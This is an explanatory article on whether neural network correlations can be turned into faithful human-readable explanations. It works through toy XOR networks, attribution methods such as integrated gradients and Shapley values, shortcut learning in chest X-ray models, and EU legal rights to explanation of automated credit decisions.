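# Can the correlations a neural network learns be translated into human-readable explanations?

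## What a network stores and what counts as explaining it

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers. Programmers decide how many numbers there are and how the program combines them. An automatic procedure called training then adjusts the numbers until the program's outputs come close to the right answers for a large collection of examples, such as labelled photographs. The finished network may recognise faces or write working code, but the numbers have no labels to show, for example, which ones help to detect eyes.

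Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers in a network do. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. That is a demanding standard. Developers design the training process but, according to the same review, in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Whether the numbers can be translated into readable sentences that are true of the network depends partly on what the numbers are and partly on what counts as an explanation.

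### Weights, activations and training

The building block of a network is the neuron, also called a unit. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and then adds one more number, the bias:

z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + b

A weight is a number, set by training, that determines how strongly one unit affects another. The neuron applies a simple function to z, and the result is its activation. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Jurafsky and Martin's (2024) textbook *Speech and Language Processing* gives an example neuron with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, z is 0.87, which ReLU would leave unchanged. If z were −0.87, the activation would be 0.

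Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. So the weights are what the network stores, and the activations are what it computes when somebody uses it. Neurons sit in layers, each layer feeding the next. The bend in ReLU makes it useful to have more than one layer, because without some such function, as Jurafsky and Martin show, any stack of layers collapses algebraically into a single one. The bend also makes networks harder to read, because a weight that matters for one input may have no effect on another, where its neuron sits at zero. Networks can also be very large; Llama 3.1 405B, a language model, has 405 billion weights and biases.

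Training begins with small random numbers. For each example the procedure compares the network's output with the right answer, measures the gap with a formula called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the loss smaller. For a network with one layer that outputs a probability ŷ when the right answer is y (0 or 1), the slope of the loss with respect to one weight is

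(ŷ − y)·xj

which is the error multiplied by the input that the weight acts on. Nothing in this expression refers to the reason why xj and y go together. The weight comes to rest when, over all the examples, the remaining error no longer correlates with that input. Deeper networks need an algorithm called backpropagation to carry the error back through the layers, but there too the corrections depend only on the data, the errors and the network's own numbers.

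This is why training finds correlations. It can also find causes, since a cause that is visible in the input will usually predict the answer, but it can't distinguish a cause from a feature that merely accompanies it unless some examples include one without the other. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A correlation that works in the training data but fails where the data differ is called a shortcut. In a medical example, a chest X-ray network recognised the hospital.

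Language models fit the same description, although people seldom think of them as classifiers. A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For a language model, the classes are the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the input "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. To write a sentence, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The first and largest stage of training needs no human labels, because the text already shows which token came next. The model learns facts, grammar and arithmetic this way. It may also learn to associate professors with the word "he", to take the textbook's example.

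### One behaviour, two mechanisms

Nine numbers are enough to show what translating weights into words involves. The task is a logical one, exclusive or (XOR for short): the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. A single neuron with a cut-off cannot do it, because no straight line separates the two "yes" cases from the two "no" cases. Two hidden neurons, meaning neurons between the input and the output, can. Jurafsky and Martin give this solution, following an earlier textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues:

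h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

The inputs x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1. The first hidden neuron counts how many inputs are on. The second stays at zero until the count passes one. If only one input is on, the activations are 1 and 0 and the output is 1. If both are on, the activations are 2 and 1 and the output is 2 − 2·1 = 0. In words, the network computes "one input is on, but not both." That is about as good as a translation can get, because it replaces nine numbers with seven words and is correct in all four possible cases.

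Now take a different network with two hidden neurons.

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

output = h1 + h2

The first neuron is positive only when x1 exceeds x2, the second is positive only when x2 exceeds x1, and the output adds them, so no neuron here counts anything.

| x1 | x2 | Counting network: h1, h2 | Output | Comparing network: h1, h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
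| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The seven-word sentence describes the behaviour that both networks share, meaning which output goes with which input. It leaves out the mechanism, the steps from input to output. Describing the mechanisms takes two different sentences, perhaps "count the inputs that are on, then subtract twice the excess over one" and "check whether either input exceeds the other".

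The difference between the two networks matters even when their outputs agree, because they discard different information. In the counting network, the hidden activations are the same whichever single input is on, so they can't be used to tell which one it was. The comparing network's hidden activations do show which one it was, but they are the same when both inputs are on as when both are off. The networks can also give different outputs outside the four cases. When both inputs are set to 0.5, the counting network outputs 1 and the comparing network outputs 0. A person could have predicted this from the mechanism but not from the sentence alone.

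Behavioural tests cannot always show which mechanism a network uses, however many are run. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) constructs two networks, one with looped connections and one a simple chain, that have the same statistical relation between input and output at a given delay. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart, but recording from one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 favouring one network over the other after about 17 trials. Recording from only some of the units can also fail, because the paper describes other cases where different mechanisms produce identical partial recordings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) accepts that an input-output function does not reveal how a network carries it out, but argues that researchers have overlooked many ways behavioural data can suggest what mechanism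 to look for.

Even with full access to a network, several explanations may still fit it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on the same XOR task and searched it exhaustively for circuits, which are sets of units and connections that carry out a recognisable step. They found 85 circuits that gave every answer correctly when run alone, and each could be read, on average, as 536 different combinations of logic gates. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000, while training one network on several tasks at once lowered it. These totals overstate the number of different algorithms, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. Still, no network in their main experiments had exactly one circuit interpretation.

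The problem also seems to occur outside toy networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that a circuit search in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion weights finds circuits that differ in structure but are interchangeable in function. Méloux and colleagues concede that someone who wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, but that the lack of one is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know how the network really works.

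### Scores, mechanisms and sentences

Researchers use the word "explanation" for at least three things: an attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output; an account of the internal computation; and a sentence in ordinary language. For example, the counting network outputs 0 when both inputs are on. A simple way to score an input is to switch it off and measure how the output changes. Switching off either input raises the output to 1, so x1 and x2 each score −1. The internal account is that the count is 2, the excess is 1, and 2 − 2·1 = 0. The sentence might be "the answer is no because both inputs are on".

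This switching method gives the same scores for the comparing network because it uses only inputs and outputs. The scores can be perfectly accurate and carry no information about mechanism. The internal account does differ between the two networks, but it takes more work. Sharkey and colleagues divide that work into breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. The sentence is the easiest to read but the hardest to classify, because it could summarise the scores, summarise the mechanism, or just be a plausible remark. Readers need to know how someone arrived at it to tell which.

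Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, distinguish local explanations, which concern a single prediction, from global ones, which concern the model's overall behaviour. With x1 on and x2 off, "the output is 1 because x1 is on" is a fair explanation of that decision. It is wrong as an explanation of the whole network, because turning x2 on as well returns the output to 0. Someone whose application a network has rejected mostly wants a local explanation, while an engineer who has to judge what the network will do next year needs a global one, which even many local explanations may not provide.

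### Faithfulness, completeness and ablation

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network does or computes. An explanation can match a network's behaviour without describing its computation. For example, "one input is on, but not both" is faithful to the behaviour of both small networks on all four inputs, but it doesn't describe how either network computes its output. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues measure faithfulness to behaviour by the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the full network's. They also point to a stricter notion, which requires that the parts left out of the circuit make little difference. We call this requirement completeness, the degree to which an explanation includes everything that contributes to the behaviour.

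The usual tool for checking either property is ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of a network to see how its output changes. If we set h2 to zero in both small networks, the counting network outputs 2 when both inputs are on and is right in the other three cases. The comparing network is wrong only when x2 alone is on. Ablation therefore distinguishes two mechanisms that give the same outputs on all four inputs when the networks are intact.

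However, the result depends on the choice of replacement. In the counting network, h2 averages 0.25 over the four inputs. Replacing it with that average instead of zero changes the outputs to −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, all of which are wrong. Both replacements are defensible, but they give different impressions of what h2 did.

An incomplete explanation can easily pass a test, as a combination of the two small networks shows. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a construction in one of its arguments that runs networks side by side and averages their outputs. Suppose we combine the two small networks this way and count any result above 0.25 as "yes". Somebody explains the combined network by describing the counting half alone, then tests the explanation by switching off the comparing half. The outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so all four decisions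 are right and the explanation passes. But the comparing half also gets all four right when the counting half is switched off. The explanation named a real and sufficient mechanism but omitted half of what was going on. Detecting the omission takes two separate ablations, one of the parts the explanation leaves out and one of the parts it names.

Readers can compare explanations as different as a heat map on an X-ray and a paragraph about a language model on four points: what the researchers traced (inputs, internal parts or only outputs), how long the explanation is, how much of the network's behaviour it covers, and what test it passed. For the counting network, the researchers traced every weight. The explanation takes seven words for the behaviour or thirteen for the mechanism, covers all possible inputs, and passed a complete check by hand.

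None of these answers fully works for larger networks. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so tracing neurons one by one does not give each a single meaning. The explanation may grow with the network, and researchers disagree about whether a faithful one must then be too long to use. Each additional on/off input also doubles the number of cases to test. Thirty such inputs give more than a billion cases, so researchers check a sample, and an explanation can hold throughout that sample but fail on inputs from elsewhere.

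## A chest X-ray network that recognised the hospital

A network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays can do well on new images from the hospitals that supplied its training data and worse on images from elsewhere. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured this drop across three American hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. The network could identify where an X-ray came from, and their main hypothesis was that it used this as a shortcut, since some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others.

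The study used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a patient-care network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Zech and colleagues attribute the gap partly to a broader labelling rule at Mount Sinai and partly to sicker patients, since most of its images came from portable scanners used on people too unstable to go to the radiology department.

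They trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small sets of weights at every position in an image. Each had about seven million weights and biases. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
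|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In the bottom row, the network trained on both hospitals scores 0.931 on the pooled images but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The pooled score can be higher because Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia and NIH supplied 80% of those without it. Most of the pairs that make up the pooled AUC therefore compare a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia to an NIH patient without it, and knowing the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scores 0.861.

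The same network had also learned some signs of pneumonia itself, because it still scored 0.815 in Indiana, where recognising either hospital's habits should not help much. That figure is rough, since Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images.

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. A further network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, and classified all 6,254 images correctly. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with their colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

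These networks show that the pixels contain information about the hospital. To test whether a network trained on pneumonia uses that information, Zech and colleagues also changed the training data. They drew samples of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varying how the cases were divided between the hospitals. With 5% at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled images and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the pooled images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. That pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital to predict the disease.

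### Tracing an output back to pixels

To find out what in an X-ray revealed the hospital, the researchers used heatmaps. These are attributions drawn over an image, with bright colours for high scores.

The simplest kind is the plain gradient, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used to make what it called saliency maps. Take the network's score S for one class, such as "pneumonia". Run backpropagation as in training, but carry it all the way to the pixels and leave the weights alone. The result for pixel i is

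E_i = ∂S/∂x_i

which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter and all the others stayed the same. For a single neuron without ReLU, the gradient is just the list of weights. For a deep network it is different for every image, because the image determines which neurons sit at zero.

Class activation maps, which *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced, start from the last convolutional layer. The units in this layer form a coarse grid over the image, with several kinds of unit, or channels, at each grid cell. The network adds up each channel's activations over the grid, multiplies each sum by a weight for the class, and adds the results. Write f_k(x, y) for the activation of channel k at cell (x, y), and w_k for that channel's weight for the class. Then

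S = Σ_k w_k · Σ_(x,y) f_k(x, y)

Because this is only addition and multiplication, we can change the order and ask how much each cell contributed:

M(x, y) = Σ_k w_k · f_k(x, y)

If a cell has activations 3 and 1 in two channels with weights 2 and −1, it contributes 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. The cells' contributions add up exactly to the score. But the method explains only this last step, not why channel k was active at that cell. A later variant, Grad-CAM, gets the channel weights from gradients, so it also works on networks that don't end in this kind of sum.

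Zech and colleagues applied the idea to the network that identified the hospital. For each cell in its 7 × 7 grid, they calculated the probability of each hospital from that cell alone. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% probability. The corners contributed most. On individual images, the brightest spot was often a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Covering the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because most of the image also contained information about it.

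A third method, integrated gradients, deals with a weakness of the plain gradient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the weakness with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

At x = 0 the output is 1 − 1 = 0. It rises in step with x until both reach 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, so a heatmap made from the gradient would assign the input no importance, even though only the input could have moved the output from 0 to 1.

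Integrated gradients compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, usually a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, collects the gradient at every point on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that each pixel travelled:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, so the path runs through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 while α is below 0.5 and 0 afterwards. Its average is 0.5, and 2 · 0.5 = 1, so the input's attribution equals the whole change in the output. The attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. (This differs from the completeness of a circuit.) In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

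The scores depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel doesn't change between baseline and input, so it scores zero even if the network depends on its being black. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) describes the choice of baseline as an open research question. The scores also depend on the choice of a straight path from baseline to input. If a function outputs the smaller of two inputs, and these go from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, whereas Shapley values, an attribution method from game theory, give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result seems somewhat subjective. Other researchers also found counterexamples to their original mathematical claims that the method is unique, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*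 (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023), which offers four new sets of conditions that single the method out.

One of the original requirements for integrated gradients is that two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions, even if they compute that output differently. The method meets this requirement, so its heatmaps don't reveal the mechanism, and neither do the scores from switching inputs off.

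### COVID-19 and the marker in the corner

In 2020 many groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a network and its training data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). The 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection assembled from journal figures and websites, while the negative ones all came from the NIH. Any difference between the two sources, medical or not, therefore predicted the disease perfectly.

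The network did well on held-out images from the same sources as its training data, but by the authors' calculation it lost about half its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem, as did networks trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first collection. The latter result surprised the authors, who had expected a dataset from a single region to contain fewer shortcuts.

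DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, taken from the COVID-negative training images. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Others highlighted the left-right markers, the bottom corners of the image or the diaphragm, and in one positive image the diaphragm was the only highlighted region. They also trained generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce convincing images, to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and back. These networks altered the lung fields as a radiologist might expect, but they also frequently added or removed markers.

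They then tested the suspicion by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these swaps had a larger effect on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. This is only one pair of images, but it is much stronger evidence than the heatmap alone because it is an intervention with a control.

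A test at another hospital might not have exposed every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at new hospitals as well as the ones where they were trained. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both places, a network can use it and still do well on the test.

### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

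The marker experiment succeeded because the heatmaps pointed at something real, but heatmaps can also look convincing when they contain almost no information about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output down, until nothing from training remained. At each stage they redrew the heatmaps, which should change if they reflect what the network learned.

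Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed under randomisation. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through each ReLU, produced nearly the same picture throughout. With integrated gradients, the ranking of the signed scores lost all correlation with the original almost immediately, but a person could still make out the bird in the photograph after several stages of randomisation. The bird stayed visible because the formula multiplies the gradient by x − x′. With a black baseline, x − x′ is the photograph itself, which shows through whatever the gradient is.

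In their second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks on them until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. On new images, such a network can only guess. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the network had recognised it. The researchers compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a standard program that traces outlines without using a trained network.

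Later papers qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images. In a photograph of one bird, a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of the bird because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object and passed, as the plain gradient did. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomisation, and that the result depends on how one randomises.

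Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps change a lot when the weights are randomised, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion goes too far, because the plain gradient passed the 2018 checks yet gives zero credit to the only input in the example above. Passing the check shows only that a map depends on the weights, though failing it is a good reason not to use a method for debugging a network.

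### Looking for a shortcut that nobody suspects

A hospital engineer who receives a trained network usually doesn't know which shortcuts to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recreated this situation with shortcuts they planted themselves. In one experiment, a network estimated age group from X-rays of hands, and the researchers pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto the training images of children before puberty. In other versions, the shortcut was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other images changed the answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. They counted a network as normal if every planted shortcut had this effect less than 10% of the time.

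The researchers compared four kinds of heatmap using an index of visual similarity, on which unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. When the image contained the tag and the network relied on it, the maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. But the maps of normal networks, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal map, so an engineer who saw the tag highlighted could easily blame a sound network. None of the methods worked reliably for the blurred background.

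The engineer may also have no tagged images to look at. On clean images, three of the four methods produced different maps for the two networks, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. This difference helps little in practice, because the engineer has no normal network for comparison. Even with one, a difference between two maps of a clean image would not reveal that the network relies on a tag.

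The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When the classifier had a planted shortcut, people who saw no explanation gave a median rating of 4. People who saw heatmaps were more cautious but did not reject it, giving a median of 3 whether or not they had been warned about possible shortcuts. The only group that clearly rejected the faulty classifiers, with a median of 2, had been warned and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user has defined in advance.

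*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this conclusion. According to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and the paper proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on that task. Even so, the COVID-19 study doesn't contradict Adebayo and colleagues, because the markers were visible in the images and Zech's group had reported them as a problem two years earlier. Joseph Janizek, who co-wrote the COVID-19 study, told the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science (2021) that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that problems become clear only after looking at many.

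More recent work on medical images often examines the data instead. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, from 2023, uses a separate network to detect each possible shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If a detector can separate the COVID-positive from the COVID-negative images in a dataset better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available early collection, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method can find differences that are hard to see, but only if somebody has thought to build a detector for them. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from 2025, presents a broader, free set of tools that screens large X-ray collections and picks out a subset for people to inspect. Neither method explains a network, because a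 dataset may contain a shortcut that a particular network never learned.

### From a bright region to a sentence

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the network's output, and by how much. In Zech's study, the heatmap highlighted a corner of the X-ray, and the researchers recognised a metal token there and knew why technicians use it. "The network identifies the hospital partly by its metal tokens" is a short, readable explanation, but most of its content came from people looking at the X-ray.

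This matters most when the bright region is where a doctor would want it. If a map highlights the lungs, the network may be responding to signs of infection or to the sharpness of the image, which can be measured in the lungs as well as anywhere else. The map would look the same in both cases. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a study in which Bassi and Attux found evidence of dataset bias even though the heatmaps agreed with areas that radiologists considered important. However, *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, a review from October 2025, states that pictures of highlighted lesions give clinicians reliable support for decisions.

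A heatmap also can't express a relation between inputs. For example, when both inputs to the counting network for exclusive or are on and the baseline has both off, integrated gradients gives each input a score of 0. Along the path from the baseline, each input first raises the output and then, once the count passes one, lowers it by the same amount. The scores correctly add up to the change in output, as the method requires, because the output is 0 at both ends. But the heatmap is blank, while a sentence could explain the output as "no, because both are on".

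A heatmap is also a long explanation. Zech's networks used 224 × 224 images, so one score per pixel makes 50,176 numbers for a single decision. People can take in that many only because they see them as a picture, and they put the picture into words by guessing what the bright parts have in common. The guess can be tested. DeGrave and colleagues did this by exchanging the markers, and that experiment, rather than the heatmap, showed that the marker itself changed the network's answer.

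## A refused phone contract and the inputs to a credit score

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rates people's creditworthiness. The customer, whom the court papers call CK, wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result. The dispute went through several Austrian courts to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which decided the case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in February 2025.

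Dun & Bradstreet had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found in 2019 that this explanation, though short and readable, did not let her understand how the score came about. A second court, deciding how to enforce that finding, saw clear signs that the information was also wrong, because it showed CK to have very good credit when the actual assessment had led to a refusal.

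This second court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. The Austrian court then asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires this much disclosure, and whether the person must be able to verify the explanation.

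The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. But a company can't refuse to explain a decision just because the calculation is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. It also held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how the actual assessment came to differ from the "equal weighting" result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

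The judgment does not describe the scoring model, and the company did not have to disclose it publicly. The model may not have been a neural network, since equal weights would also fit a simple sum. The legal duty is the same in both cases, but it is much harder to meet for a network with millions of weights.

### The right to an explanation in late 2026

Lawyers had argued for years about whether this right existed. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wrote in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to explanation. The 2025 judgment settles the question for decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

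Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation for decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The affected person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even if the decision is not fully automated.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. Those duties are in Chapter III of the Act, and the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists credit scoring among the systems affected. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the Omnibus did not postpone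 began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 86 is not in Chapter III, so it may already apply. But it covers only high-risk systems, and most of the rules for those systems do not apply yet. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for someone a scoring system has turned down.

Two cases before the Court of Justice concern what Article 86 requires. In *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, a Bulgarian court asks whether a consumer is entitled to learn how a service provider's system works and which elements it uses. According to the questions EU Law Radar reproduces, the other case concerns whether it is enough for an expert to have checked the AI's result. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, wrote in May that neither case could succeed on Article 86 at that point. BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under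 AI decision making* (2026), argues for the right on behalf of consumer organisations, saying that people can't challenge a wrong or unfair decision if they don't know why a company made it.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

None of these laws requires a particular technique. A common approach is to divide the score among the inputs, so an applicant can see how many points each item on her record contributed. Shapley values do this with a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a game's winnings among its players, treating the inputs as the players and the score as the winnings.

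In a made-up refusal score that starts at 0, more points make a refusal more likely. A late payment alone adds 20 points and a short address history alone adds 10, but both together add 50. For an applicant with both, Shapley values divide the 50 points by averaging what each factor adds when it is counted first and when it is counted second. The late payment adds 20 points if counted first and 40 if counted second, when it raises the score from 10 to 50, so its Shapley value is 30. The address history adds 10 if counted first and 30 if counted second, so its Shapley value is 20.

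With more inputs, the method averages over every order in which they could arrive. Write N for the set of all n inputs, S for a group of inputs that does not include input i, and v(S) for the score when only the inputs in S are present. Then

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is the change in the score when input i joins the group S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With two inputs, each share is one half, so the formula gives the averages above. The values always add up to the full change in the score, here 30 + 20 = 50.

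A model usually needs a value for every input, so it can't run without an applicant's income. SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, typically replaces a missing input with values from other people in the training data and averages the results. An applicant's explanation therefore depends partly on whom the company compares her with. The number of groups also doubles with each added input. Seven inputs give 128 groups, and a computer can calculate all of them, but twenty give more than a million, so programs usually calculate only a sample of them.

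LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) generates many applicants who resemble the real one, runs the model on each, and fits a straight-line formula to the results. The weights in that formula are the explanation, and they depend on what counts as resembling the applicant, even when the model stays the same. In the example, suppose LIME uses only the applicant's own record, which scores 50, and the two records that differ from it in one item, which score 10 without the late payment and 20 without the address history. The formula that fits them gives the late payment 40 points and the address history 30. If LIME also uses the record with neither item and counts all four equally, the best fit gives 30 and 20, the same as the Shapley values.

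### What the scores cannot say about a change

Unlike the model above, in which the two items reinforce each other, an additive model might always add 30 points for a late payment and 20 for a short address history.

| Items on the record | Reinforcing model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Late payment only | 20 | 30 |
| Short address history only | 10 | 20 |
| Both | 50 | 50 |
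| Shapley value of the late payment | 30 | 30 |
| Shapley value of the address history | 20 | 20 |

An applicant with both items gets identical explanations from the two models. But suppose the late payment was a clerical error and the company removes it. Her score falls to 10 in the reinforcing model and to 20 in the additive one. If the company refuses anyone with more than 15 points, the correction gets her a contract only under the reinforcing model. She can't tell from the Shapley values which model scored her, because they average the late payment's effect on a clean record with its effect on hers, and she needs only its effect on hers.

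Removing an input can also have the same effect in two models even when its Shapley values differ. In a third model, a late payment always adds 40 points and a short address history always adds 10. Removing the late payment leaves 10 points, as in the reinforcing model, but the late payment's Shapley value is 40 instead of 30.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that this is a general problem. Its main theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, which here can be a set of cases instead of a single one. It is linear if, when a model just adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would get on its own. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

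The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the case being explained, and that some of the baseline lies further away. It also assumes that the model comes from a family flexible enough to behave one way near the case and follow a different, piecewise linear function everywhere else. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this second assumption. The refusal score illustrates the theorem but is not covered by it, because its inputs can only be on or off. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the same proof works for discrete inputs with more than a few values.

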